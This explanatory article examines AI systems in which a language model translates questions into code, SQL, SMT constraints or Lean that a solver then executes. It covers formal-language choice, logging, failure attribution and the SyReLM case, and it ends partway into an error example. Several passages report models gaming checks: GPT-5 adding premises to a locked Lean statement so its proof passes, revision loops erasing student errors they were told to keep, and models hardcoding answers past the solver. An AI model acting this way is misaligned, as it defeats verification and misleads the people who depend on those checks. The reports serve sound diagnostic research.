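# Diagnosing AI systems that split language understanding from symbolic computation

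## What it means to split language understanding from symbolic computation

Some AI systems answer a question in two stages. First, a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, translates the question into a formal expression such as an equation, a computer program or a database query. Conventional software then computes the answer from that expression. This design combines the language model's ability to handle varied phrasing with the software's ability to calculate exactly. Developers of these systems often say that the split also makes errors easier to find and the whole system easier to interpret.

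### One problem from text to answer

Jason grew 37 watermelons and 30 pumpkins, and Sandy grew 11 watermelons. How many watermelons are there altogether? Dutta, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Frugal LMs Trained to Invoke Symbolic Solvers Achieve Parameter-Efficient Arithmetic Reasoning*, use this problem to introduce SyReLM, a system in which a small language model writes a Python program. Shortened, the program looks like this:

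```
x1 = 37   # watermelons, Jason
x3 = 11   # watermelons, Sandy
print(x1 + x3)
```

The Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, carries out the addition and prints 48. By then the model has already interpreted the question by picking out the watermelons, leaving out the pumpkins and choosing addition. If the program added all three numbers instead, the interpreter would print 78 and report no error, because 37 + 30 + 11 is valid arithmetic.

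The *language component* turns the text into the program. The program is the *formal expression*, and the interpreter is the *solver*, the symbolic part that computes an answer from a formal expression by fixed rules. A system divided this way is a *split system*. An *undivided model* reads the question and computes the answer itself, often by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary language, which researchers call chain of thought.

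*Formalization* means translating ordinary text into a formal expression. Researchers call it *autoformalization* when a model does the translating. A *faithful* formalization preserves the text's full meaning and adds nothing. The program that prints 78 runs without error but is unfaithful, so the *execution rate*, the share of formal expressions that the solver can run, is only an upper limit on the share of correct translations.

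### Four kinds of solver

A Python interpreter is one of several possible solvers. The table lists four common solvers, with an example of what the language component could write for each on the watermelon problem.

| Solver | Formal expression | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | `print(37 + 11)` | 48 |
| Database engine | `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM harvest WHERE crop = 'watermelon'` | 48, from a table that lists the three harvests |
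| SMT solver | `j = 37`, `s = 11`, `t = j + s` | Values that fit all the constraints, with `t = 48` |
| Lean proof checker | `theorem total : 37 + 11 = 48 := rfl` | Acceptance, or an error message |

A database engine looks up and combines stored records in response to a query, usually written in SQL. *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018) observes that most published work on turning questions into queries assumes an executor of this kind that always returns the same result for the same query.

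An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver searches for values that meet all of a given set of constraints. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives Z3 and cvc5 as examples. These programs combine a search over true-or-false choices with special procedures for domains such as arithmetic and arrays. They are powerful inside those domains, but they cannot decide every question expressible in logic.

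Lean works differently from the other three. It is a language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, with a small program, the kernel, that checks each proof. A person or another program has to supply both the statement and the proof, and in current systems a language model often does this. Jiang and colleagues stress that the kernel's acceptance establishes only that this exact statement follows from the stated logic, axioms and libraries. The statement may still differ from the one the mathematician had in mind.

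Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, illustrates the gap with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right and compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. This mistake would come to light because no proof of a false statement could pass the kernel. A mistranslation that was true and provable would not be exposed this way.

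### How the architecture developed

The split is much older than today's language models. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) traces it to the 1960s and to early systems such as LUNAR, which answered questions from a database about moon rocks, and SHRDLU, which answered questions and carried out commands in a toy world of blocks. Both relied on hand-written rules that were hard to extend beyond a narrow domain.

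This work grew into the field of semantic parsing. In Liang's running example, the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" becomes max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), and executing that expression gives 7. Liang treats understanding language and executing the expression as separate jobs because a person can understand the question without working out the answer. He also notes that the separation lets developers improve each component in isolation.

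Starting in the 1990s, researchers replaced the hand-written rules with statistical learning. At first they trained parsers on questions paired with correct expressions. Later they found that they could use questions paired with answers instead, which ordinary crowdworkers could supply cheaply. But this kind of training rewards every expression that evaluates to the right answer, including incorrect expressions. If the question asks for the largest prime below 10, an expression for the largest prime below 8, 9 or 11 also evaluates to 7 and would earn the same credit as the correct one.

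The idea returned in a new form with large language models. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, May 2022) described an architecture from AI21 Labs in which a router sends each input to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. Large models at the time performed well on two-digit addition but gave nonsensical answers to four-digit sums. The MRKL design therefore used the language model only to extract the right numbers and operations from the text, and the calculator did the arithmetic.

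Later in 2022, Program-aided Language Models (PAL), by Gao and colleagues, and Program of Thoughts, by Chen and colleagues, expanded the language component's job from filling in a calculator's inputs to writing whole programs. In both methods, the developer prompts the model with a few worked examples, without changing the model itself, and a Python interpreter runs the programs it writes.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) built a similar system for interpretability and added planning software and the logic language Datalog to the solvers. Without the solver, when the model (OpenAI's Codex) had to predict the result of its own program, accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but rose by 2.9 points on a set of kitchen tasks for a robot. In the kitchen tasks, each step of the answer corresponds directly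 to a step the model has already written, so little is left to compute. *Logic-LM* (2023) applied the same pattern to logic puzzles, with the explicit condition that the reasoning is sound only if the model has formulated the problem correctly.

By 2024 developers were also training the translator itself, as Dutta and colleagues did with SyReLM, instead of relying on prompts alone.

Current models follow the two-stage order less strictly. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reason in ordinary language, run some Python, read the output and continue reasoning, with variables kept in memory between calls. In the paper's comparison, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B called the interpreter at least once on 99.7% of the mathematics problems. Other models rarely use it. Qwen3-30B-Thinking averaged 0.00 calls per attempt on a set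 of competition problems, and its accuracy was 58% with the interpreter available, compared with 66% without it.

AI systems now use proof checkers in the same kind of loop. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an agent in which GPT 5.2 drafts Lean code, looks up definitions in Lean's mathematical library, reads the compiler's error messages and revises. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using agents that combine a model with Lean, at a few hundred dollars per problem. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, around 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena.

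In such systems, the presence of a solver doesn't show whether the solver or the language model did the computing. Cheng and colleagues show a Qwen3 model working through a counting problem in prose and arriving at 2420/32, or 75.625, which cannot be right because a count has to be a whole number. The model then wrote its flawed assumptions into code and ran it in a single Python call. Python executed the code correctly, but the code used integer division, which dropped the fraction, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

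### The parallel with schoolchildren

Dutta and colleagues base part of their case for the split on the steps that teachers give pupils for solving word problems: name the quantities, assign the known numbers to them, work out how the quantities relate, identify the one the question asks for, solve for it, and calculate. The steps up to identifying the unknown require reading, while solving and calculating follow rules that a machine can apply without the text.

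Research on children gives some support for treating language understanding and symbolic computation as different skills. Powell and Fuchs (2014), in *Does Early Algebraic Reasoning Differ as a Function of Students’ Difficulty*, tested 789 second-grade pupils on calculation and word problems in the autumn, then on early algebra (solving equations and working with functions) in the spring. Difficulty with algebra was more strongly associated with difficulty with word problems than with difficulty with calculation. Dutta and colleagues cite the study for a slightly different comparison, that word problems are tied more closely to algebra than to calculation.

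The evidence is limited even for children. Fuchs, Powell and colleagues (2014) note in *Does calculation or word‐problem instruction provide a stronger route to prealgebraic knowledge?* that correlational studies dominate this literature, and a correlation does not show that one difficulty causes the other. For software, the finding is an analogy that makes the division of labour plausible, but only measuring a particular system can show whether it benefits.

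Teachers also have a test that carries over more directly. They check whether a pupil has understood a word problem by setting it again with different numbers. Suppose a pupil answers the watermelon question by adding the largest number to the smallest, and gets the correct answer, 37 + 11 = 48. If Jason grows 5 watermelons instead of 37, the right answer is 16, but the pupil's rule gives 30 + 5 = 35. A rule like this, which produces right answers on familiar cases without depending on what the question asks, is a *shortcut*. New numbers do not catch every shortcut. A pupil who always adds the first number to the last will be right with any numbers until the teacher changes the order of the sentences.

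### Three claims behind the word "interpretable"

Karpas and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits of MRKL, on the grounds that a call to the calculator gives a reason for the answer. Dutta and colleagues describe their set-up as "easy to diagnose, interpret". Statements like these tend to conflate three claims: that a person can read the formal expression, that an engineer can assign a failure to a component, and that someone can explain why the language component behaves as it does. A buyer or auditor who is told that a system is interpretable should ask which claim the developer means.

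The watermelon program is certainly readable. It is also a true record of where the answer came from, since the interpreter computed 48 from those lines and nothing else. Chain of thought offers no such guarantee, and Lyu and colleagues reproduce a case in which a model's final answer, 0, appears nowhere in the steps before it. (This link between steps and answer is what they mean by "faithful". A faithful formalization concerns the link between the text and the expression, and a system can have either one without the other.)

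Readers still need to check the code itself, because Python ignores comments and a correct comment doesn't show that the code beneath it is correct. The full version of the watermelon program has a harmless mismatch of this kind: its comments list three variables, including one for the pumpkins, but the code assigns values to only two.

Size is a greater obstacle, because an expression can be open to inspection for months without anyone inspecting it. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest results in mathematics. According to the Xena blog, understanding just the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

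Assigning failures to components matters because different faults need different repairs. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance*, a study of people solving word problems, points out that someone who cannot picture the problem and someone who slips in the arithmetic both get a wrong answer but need different help. The two faults are easier to tell apart in a split system. If the program adds the pumpkins and the system answers 78, the sum is correct, so the fault lies in the translation. Karpas and colleagues use this reasoning to attribute all of their system's arithmetic errors to what the model passed to the calculator. The inference holds as long as the solver works properly and the system reports what the solver returned.

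Diagnosis also needs a wrong answer to start from, so it misses bad reasoning that reaches a correct one. Lyu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge reasoning chains that had led to correct answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the workers rated only 66.7% of the chains as completely correct, and most of their objections were sound. One chain correctly answered that Karachi had been part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but relied on the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Because each question has only two possible answers, a bad chain often reaches the right one.

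Explaining the language component's behaviour is harder, even when its expressions are readable and faults can be traced to one component. Suppose two language components both turn the watermelon problem into `37 + 11`. One picks out the quantities that count watermelons. The other adds the first and last numbers in any text that contains the word "many". The solver returns 48 for both. When the second component fails on a reordered problem, an engineer can read the bad expression and correctly blame the translation, but still not know what rule produced it or which other questions the component will get wrong.

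This is because reading and fault-finding both work on the component's output. An engineer can compare the expression with the text or with a correct expression, but neither comparison shows how the component produced it. Lyu and colleagues guarantee that their system's answer follows from the program, but they call the translation stage "still opaque" and conclude that the pipeline is "not entirely interpretable".

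## Choosing the formal language and what to record

The developer's choice of formal language affects which mistakes an engineer can spot in the language component's output and which ones the solver rejects. Anyone trying to reconstruct a failure afterwards also depends on what the developer chose to record.

### Five formal languages compared

| Formal language | What it can express | What a reader can check | What the solver rejects unaided |
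|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted pseudocode | Short chains of arithmetic | Every line, without knowing how to program | Lines that break the format |
| Python | Any computation | Short programs, line by line | Invalid syntax, and crashes such as an undefined variable |
| SQL | Selecting, combining and adding up stored records | Filters and totals, for a reader who also knows the tables | Invalid syntax, unknown tables or columns |
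| First-order logic for an SMT solver | Facts, rules and equations, in any order | Each constraint against a sentence of the text | Invalid syntax and contradictions; also ambiguity, if the system checks for a second answer |
| Lean | Any mathematics whose definitions exist in Lean | The statement, together with every definition it relies on | Invalid syntax, mismatched types, faulty proofs |

None of these solvers would reject a translation of the watermelon problem that counts the pumpkins. A SQL query without the filter on crops returns 78, just as the Python program does. An SMT solver finds exactly one total that fits the constraints. Lean accepts a proof that 37 + 30 + 11 = 78 because the equation is true.

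In database work, the standard term for a query that runs but returns the wrong data is a semantic error. *TAHOE* (2026) separates these from syntax errors, which the database engine rejects. The result of a semantic error may give no sign that anything is wrong. In *TAHOE*'s example, a query ending in `LIMIT 1` returns a single row although the user wanted ties included. In *SQLens* (2025), a query returns 0 where the right answer is 26.

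An SMT solver can catch more than a Python interpreter, and it also takes over part of the reasoning. Dutta and colleagues illustrate SyReLM's pseudocode with a problem about Jerry, who has 7 action figures on a shelf, adds some, removes 10 and ends up with 8. With simplified labels, the solution looks like this:

```
var1 = [find](figures at first)     # 7
var2 = [find](figures taken away)   # 10
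var3 = [subtract](var1, var2)       # 7 - 10 = -3
var4 = [find](figures at the end)   # 8
var5 = [subtract](var4, var3)       # 8 - (-3) = 11
```

To write this, the language component had to work out that the unknown number equals 8 − (7 − 10). For an SMT solver, it could write `7 + added - 10 = 8`, following the order of the story, and leave the rearranging to the solver. In *SatLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the rearranging "planning" and distinguish it from parsing the text and executing the plan. A language model has to both parse and plan when it writes a program, but only has to parse when it writes constraints.

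The difference mattered for the models of the time. On word problems that people had solved with systems of equations, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 reached 69.4% with constraints and 43.4% with Python programs. On all of GSM8K, it reached 71.8% with constraints and 72.7% with Python. Constraints also make diagnosis easier, because a wrong expression has fewer possible causes.

Ye and colleagues also use two warnings that a Python interpreter cannot give. If the constraints contradict each other, as *x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = *x* + 1 do, the solver reports that no solution exists. If they allow several answers, as *x* = *y* + 1 and *x* > 0 do, the system can flag the problem as ambiguous. The system can decline to answer in both cases.

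A single run on a yes-or-no question cannot distinguish "false" from "the facts do not settle it". One set-up in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) therefore runs each query twice, once as written and once negated. If both versions are compatible with the facts, the facts do not settle the question. If neither is, the facts contradict each other, and the translation is worth rechecking.

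Lean can express far more, but only where its library supplies the definitions. *MathAdv* (2026), a collection of advanced mathematics problems, reports that some questions in Riemannian geometry could not be stated in Lean. Even when a problem can be stated, Lean's checks don't measure whether a model understood it. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) had DeepSeek V4-Pro translate 186 textbook problems in one attempt each, and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether each translation meant the same as a reference version.

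| | Same meaning as the reference | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the statement | 95 | 16 |
| Lean rejects the statement | 61 | 14 |

Lean rejected 75 of the 91 faulty statements, and the 16 it accepted were all wrong in meaning. About four in five of the rejected statements had the right meaning but failed on form, so a compiler error on this set usually did not indicate a misreading.

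Human readers miss errors in Lean as well. One of the 186 problems asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* is never a whole number. In the reference version, which was supposed to be correct, every term of the sum is the same fraction, 1/(*n* + 2). *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running lightweight automatic checks for known hazards first, then having a language model screen for errors of meaning, so experts can focus on the statements it flags.

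### How the language affects the translation

A language that suits the reader is of little use if the language component writes it badly. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, compared four formal languages on logic puzzles with seven language models. They split accuracy into two factors:

overall accuracy = execution rate × execution accuracy

Execution accuracy is the share of correct answers among the expressions that run. A low execution rate suggests trouble with the notation, while low execution accuracy means that the expressions that run often give wrong answers.

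First-order logic averaged 65.29% overall accuracy across two sets of puzzles, and Pyke, a rule language based on Python, averaged 45.83%. Individual models varied much more. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 33.15% with first-order logic and 1.43% with Pyke. First-order logic in a second notation, solved by the same theorem prover, averaged 60.36%, although the small gap between notations may be noise. The researchers also left Pyke out of a third set of puzzles because standard logic programming could not practically express them.

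Execution rate alone can favour the wrong language. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write logical constraints in five formats. DIMACS, a bare format that replaces variable names with numbers, had the lowest syntax error rate on the paper's own benchmark, at 20.5%, compared with 30.3% for the Python library CPMpy. But the CPMpy formulas were much closer to human experts' formulas in which combinations of values they allowed, scoring 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.364 for DIMACS.

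Meaningful names and comments help the language component as well as the reader, even though the solver ignores them. In *PAL* (2022), Gao and colleagues removed the comments from the example programs in their prompts, and accuracy dropped slightly on two tasks. When they also replaced the variable names with random characters, accuracy fell below that of ordinary chain of thought. Ye and colleagues found that comments made the translation more faithful. Beiser and Penz, in *Making LLMs Reason?* (2025), recommend writing `Rains → WetStreet` instead of `p1 → p2` for the same reason.

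The best language also depends on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Python, the SMT solver Z3, a constraint language and plain text on 66 tasks. GPT-4o did best with Python on sorting words, with Z3 on formal fallacies and with the constraint language on law-school admission questions. On the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, it did best in plain text, without a solver. Earlier studies had found the opposite, and the researchers suggest the difference arises because newer models have trained on a lot of mathematics worked out in ordinary language. For school arithmetic, being able to check the answer is therefore now a stronger reason to use a split system than improving accuracy.

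Some systems choose a solver for each problem. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o chose among four solvers and picked the expected one 98% of the time. With solvers assigned at random, accuracy on a mixed set of problems fell from 92.1% to 29.0%. The choice of solver can go wrong, so it belongs in the record too.

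### One pass or two stages

With SQL or a complete Python program, the language component finishes its work before the solver starts. Lean needs a proof as well as a statement. If a language model writes both in one pass, it can respond to a failed proof by making the statement easier to prove, and the final file won't show the change.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) uses a two-stage design that fixes the formal statement before the proof is written. A model first translated a logic problem into Lean, using `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The model then received this locked version along with the original text and wrote the complete file. Comparing the two files exposes any change to the premises or the conclusion.

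The comparison is necessary because the lock in this experiment was only an instruction, and GPT-5 sometimes added premises in the second stage anyway. A developer can enforce the lock by having ordinary software insert the proof into the stored statement and reject any proof that adds assumptions. Locking does not correct a statement that was wrong from the start.

Developers can narrow the language component's job further. Dai and colleagues tested a design in which the model fills in a form with separate fields for the objects, hypotheses and conclusion, and a program of about 30 lines turns the form into Lean. A reader can then check each hypothesis against the text. The form produced 129 correct statements out of 186, almost as many as the 131 produced when the model revised the Lean code directly.

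Other systems have no single expression to lock. When the model in SyReLM's pseudocode version reaches an arithmetic line, it stops, a parser computes the result and appends it as a comment, and the model continues with that result in its context. Current models that call Python while reasoning work similarly. The log for these systems has to keep all the text in order and mark whether each piece came from the model or the solver.

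### What to log

For each question, a developer should store the input, the formal expression, the stated meaning of each variable, the solver's output, the final answer and every retry. This invented record for the watermelon problem shows why the whole sequence matters:

```
input      Jason grew 37 watermelons and 30 pumpkins.
           Sandy grew 11 watermelons.
           How many watermelons are there altogether?
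attempt 1  x1 = 37; print(x1 + x3)
meanings   x1: Jason's watermelons; x3: Sandy's watermelons
solver     NameError: name 'x3' is not defined
attempt 2  x1 = 37; x3 = 30; print(x1 + x3)
meanings   x1: Jason's watermelons; x3: Sandy's watermelons
solver     67
answer     67 watermelons
```

The stated meanings make the mistake easy to find, because Sandy has 11 watermelons in the text and 30 in the program. Without them, a reader would have to guess what `x3` stood for. The first attempt shows that the component initially selected the right quantities and that its only error was leaving one of them unassigned. An engineer who saw only the second attempt would conclude that the component had mixed up the two crops from the beginning.

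Retries do change meanings in practice. When Dai and colleagues fed Lean's error messages back to the model for up to three more attempts, the share of statements that Lean accepted rose from 59.7% to 75.8%. The number of accepted statements with the wrong meaning fell only from 16 to 10, because the retries repaired 14 of the original 16 but created 8 new ones, 3 of them from statements that had been entirely correct.

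*LeanSide* (2026) describes a tutoring system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. To be useful, the system has to preserve students' mistakes in translation. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. The most likely cause was a loop that revised each translation until it compiled, which repaired the student's error even though the prompt told the model to preserve it. Kim and colleagues found a related pattern with GPT-5. On problems where it added premises in only some runs, those runs averaged 2.06 attempts at the proof, compared with 1.31 for the others.

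The log should also include edits made by software. Bortolotti and colleagues automatically repair formatting faults, such as missing imports, before and after each of the model's own corrections. These repairs are probably harmless, but an engineer can confirm that only if the log keeps the text from before and after each repair.

The solver's output and the final answer need separate log entries, because a language model often rewrites the output into the answer. Xu and colleagues sort their system's failures into six types, one of which, semantic errors, combines expressions that run but are wrong with correct solver results that the model matched to the wrong answer option. An engineer can tell these two faults apart if the log has both entries. The solver's entry should also include its status, since a timeout, a contradiction and an ambiguous result need different repairs.

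### SyReLM as a worked case

SyReLM, which Dutta and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, shows the effects of these choices in one system. It used two models that were small even then, Vicuna 13B to write Python and GPT-J 6B to write the pseudocode. Its results are now mainly of historical interest, but the paper describes its design in unusual detail.

The design follows the six-step school recipe but leaves the last two steps, solving for the unknown and calculating, to the solver. The examples do not fully keep to this division. In Jerry's problem, the model had already solved for the unknown, and the parser only subtracted. For Vicuna, the paper names SymPy, a Python library that can solve equations, as the solver, but the example prompt forbids importing libraries and the printed programs do plain arithmetic. If such a program rearranges an equation wrongly, the language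 component is therefore at fault.

Dutta and colleagues wanted to combine chain-of-thought explanations with a program that a separate solver could run. They prompted the model to state the number of variables, describe each one in a comment and explain each line of code. Comments in the pseudocode, unlike those in Python, can change the result because the parser reads each starting value from the comment after `[find]`, so a wrong number there leads to a wrong answer.

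The developers froze the original model and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, which a single graphics processor could handle. They first trained the adapter to imitate 6,665 Python and 7,920 pseudocode solutions that a larger model had written and people had screened. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs and is trained to favor those that earn a high reward. The reward was the sum of four scores. The last column of the table shows these scores for a program that wrongly adds Jason's pumpkins to his watermelons.

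| Reward | Calculation | Score for `37 + 30` |
|---|---|---|
| Program runs | 1 if it does, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Number of variables | 1 minus the relative difference from a reference program | 1 |
| Matching operators | +1 for each match, −1 for each one missing, −0.5 for each unnecessary one | 1 |
| Closeness of answer | 1 minus the relative difference from the right answer | 0.60 |

This program gets full marks on three of the four rewards, because they count variables and operators without checking what the variables refer to. Only the fourth reward, which scores the answer, distinguishes it from `37 + 11`, and the program still earns more than half of that reward.

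The paper tested the system on three sets of word problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and method | SVAMP | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B, four examples in the prompt | 37.5 | 29 | 7.62 |
| Vicuna 13B, imitation training only | 42.5 | 48.3 | 29.8 |
| Vicuna 13B, PAL | 53.7 | 49.4 | 27.5 |
| Vicuna 13B, SyReLM | 56.65 | 59 | 35.2 |
| Vicuna 13B, SyReLM without the answer reward | 31.08 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
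| GPT-J 6B, imitation training only | 31.6 | 42.16 | 2.2 |
| GPT-J 6B, PAL | 22.33 | 6.79 | 8.25 |
| GPT-J 6B, SyReLM | 40.1 | 53.16 | 3.5 |

All of these rows describe split systems, including the one with four examples in the prompt. The rise from 37.5% to 56.65% on SVAMP therefore measures the benefit of training the translator and doesn't show whether splitting the system helped. The trained system leads PAL, which needs no training, by about three points on SVAMP and by more on the other two sets.

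Removing the answer reward lowered accuracy the most. Vicuna's accuracy on SVAMP fell to 31.08%, well below the 42.5% it had reached before reinforcement learning. This is probably because the remaining rewards do not distinguish a right choice of quantities from a wrong one, as the scores for `37 + 30` show. Removing any one of the other three rewards lowered accuracy by about 6 to 10 points. The paper includes no run trained on the answer reward alone.

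GPT-J's result on GSM8K is the paper's clearest evidence about the choice of language. SyReLM scored 3.5%, less than half of PAL's 8.25%, although it easily beat PAL on the other two sets. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the pseudocode, which needs long chains of statements where Python would need few. In their appendix, they add that the pseudocode cannot handle the percentages and interest in GSM8K. But it has multiplication and division, which are enough for a simple percentage, so the obstacle may be length and unfamiliarity more than a strict limit on what the language can express.

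The comparison also changes both the language and the training, since PAL used Python with no training, while SyReLM used pseudocode and a trained adapter. Training GPT-J the same way on Python would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such run. Invalid syntax explains only part of the failure. About 17% of the GSM8K pseudocode was invalid, so roughly four in five programs must have been valid but still given a wrong answer.

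SyReLM's format includes much of what a useful log needs, and Dutta and colleagues used it to sort 100 of Vicuna's wrong answers by hand. Their introduction mentions two more demanding tests: the teachers' test with changed numbers, and specially built databases that expose incorrect SQL queries. The main text applies neither to SyReLM. It bases its claim that the testbed is easy to diagnose on the readable programs and the sorting by hand.

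## Finding which component caused a failure

Dutta and colleagues read 100 wrong answers by hand and used them to illustrate three kinds of mistake. All three are in the programs rather than the interpreter that ran them. This kind of diagnosis works by elimination. If the solver is correct and received everything it needed, a wrong answer must come from the formal expression.

Karpas and colleagues trained a model to extract the numbers and the operation from questions written with digits and pass them to a calculator. When they tested it on questions that spelled the numbers out as words, only 15.6% of the answers were right. Since the calculator did the arithmetic, the model must have passed it the wrong numbers or operations. Locating the error in the model suggested changing its training examples, and a model trained on number words scored about 99% on both kinds of question.

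Engineers assign blame in ordinary software in a similar way. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a tax program in which one component computes income, another computes deductions and a third writes the tax return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the engineer blames the income component, since the deductions component handled its input correctly. Engineers can make this judgment because a specification defines what each component should return for any input.

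Learned components have no such specification. In a split system, the solver has one, but the component that translates text into expressions does not. Nobody can write down the right expression for every possible text, but a person can usually judge whether a given expression matches its text.

### Conditions for the argument

The solver has to be correct, which is safe to assume of an interpreter adding two numbers but less safe to assume of a large logic solver. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) points to numerous reports of solvers having bugs and returning faulty answers, and attributes these faults to the constant demand for faster algorithms. If a solver returns values for the variables, an engineer can check them against the constraints. If it reports that no solution exists, there are no values to check, so some solvers also produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

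The solver also needs all the relevant facts. A correct SQL query for the watermelon problem returns 37 if someone forgot to enter Sandy's harvest in the table. The query and the database engine both work properly, and the fault is in the data.

Third, the language component must not bypass the solver by working out the answer itself and writing it into the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports this in 9% of its programs. A wrong number written in this way is still a fault in the expression, but it may come from bad arithmetic rather than a misreading.

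Finally, the solver may run out of time, and how often this happens varies with the task. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026), timeouts made up 6.2% of failures on one set of problems and 2.2% on another. In *Draft-and-Prune* by Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), the SMT solver Z3 exceeded its 30-second limit on only 3 of 9,200 programs. The language component can still be the cause of a timeout, because it can produce an expression that is correct but written in a form that takes the solver too long to process.

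### Sorting the failures

These conditions lead to four questions that an engineer can ask about each wrong answer, using the log.

| Question | Where to look | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the expression run? | The solver's error message | The expression breaks the rules of the formal language, or the software could not find it in the model's output |
| Is the expression right? | The text and the expression, side by side | The language component mistranslated the text |
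| Did the solver finish? | The solver's status | The problem is too hard for the time limit, or the expression is correct but slow |
| Does the final answer match the solver's result? | The last two entries in the log | The reporting step changed the result |

The expected answer is worth checking first. Ni and colleagues tested their system on 230 questions from a law-school admission test and found that the answer key was wrong for eight and that a ninth question did not match its text. Their system missed only about 50 questions, so errors in the key could account for a noticeable part of its apparent failures.

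*Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) automates a similar sequence for programs that solve problems such as route planning. The method checks whether the program stayed within its time and memory limits, then whether the output was valid, then whether it met the problem's constraints. For each problem, it records the first check that failed. Unlike a single score, this record distinguishes a program that timed out from one that returned a well-formed route visiting the same customer twice.

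However, recording only the first failure can hide a later one. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues described earlier, 14 of the statements that Lean rejected also had the wrong meaning. An engineer who repaired only their form would have produced statements that ran but still had the wrong meaning.

An output can also fail to run for reasons that have little to do with formal language. Bortolotti and colleagues separately counted outputs that lacked the tags marking where the formula begins and ends. The model mistral-nemo left out the tags 41 times and wrote code that crashed 23 times, while gpt-oss-120b never left out the tags and wrote code that crashed once. Missing tags call for a clearer prompt or more tolerant software around the model, and they don't show how well the model translates.

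### Counting the failures

With the failures sorted, the formula from the previous section, in which accuracy equals the execution rate times the accuracy among expressions that run, shows where the losses are. Suppose a system receives 1,000 problems, 940 of its expressions run, and 846 of those give the right answer:

accuracy = 940/1,000 × 846/940 = 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.846

The system failed 60 problems because the expression did not run and 94 because the expression ran but gave a wrong answer. Fixing every expression that did not run would add at most 60 right answers, or about 54 if the fixed expressions were right as often as those that already ran. Diagnosing the other 94 failures requires the remaining three questions in the table.

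Developers may define a successful run differently, so readers should check the definitions before comparing two systems this way. Ni and colleagues' system writes up to 20 programs for each multiple-choice question, keeps only those that allow exactly one answer option, and takes a majority vote among them. A question counts towards the execution rate only if at least one program is kept. With GPT-4, this gave 91.7% × 85.5% = 78.4%.

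The definition matters most when the system writes a single program per question. In that setting, GPT-4o had an execution rate of 44.6% and an accuracy of 89.4% among surviving programs, for an overall accuracy of 39.9%. In a separate test, apparently without the discarding step, the same model had an execution rate of 97.4% and an accuracy of 46.9% among running programs, for an overall accuracy of 45.7%. The first results suggest that the model can barely write the formal language, while the second suggest that it writes the language well but often mistranslates. Most of the difference comes from how the developers defined a successful execution.

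Execution rate can rise while overall accuracy falls. When Ni and colleagues allowed three rounds of repairs instead of two, the execution rate rose from 97.4% to 97.8%, but overall accuracy fell from 45.7% to 36.5%. With only 230 questions, chance may explain part of the drop.

The 846 right answers also need checking, because some may come from wrong expressions. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) uses the term "verdict-preserving unfaithfulness" for cases where an expression runs and gives the same verdict as a correct one but is not logically equivalent to it.

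An engineer can estimate how many right answers rest on wrong expressions by reading a random sample. If 6 of 100 do, the best estimate for all 846 right answers is about 51, which leaves roughly 795 problems that the system translated correctly. Because the sample is small, the true number of wrong expressions could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 105. That range is still narrow enough to show whether the language component's real error rate is close to the rate calculated from the answers alone.

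### Two of SyReLM's errors

Dutta and colleagues took their 100 wrong answers from SVAMP. They give one example of each kind of mistake but do not say how common each was.

One problem describes a series of 11 books and 17 movies and asks how many more movies than books you have read if you read 7 of the books and watched 21 of the movies. The right answer is 14. These are the lines of the program that matter:

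```
#number of movies = 21
number of books = 7
difference = number_of_movies - number_of_books
```

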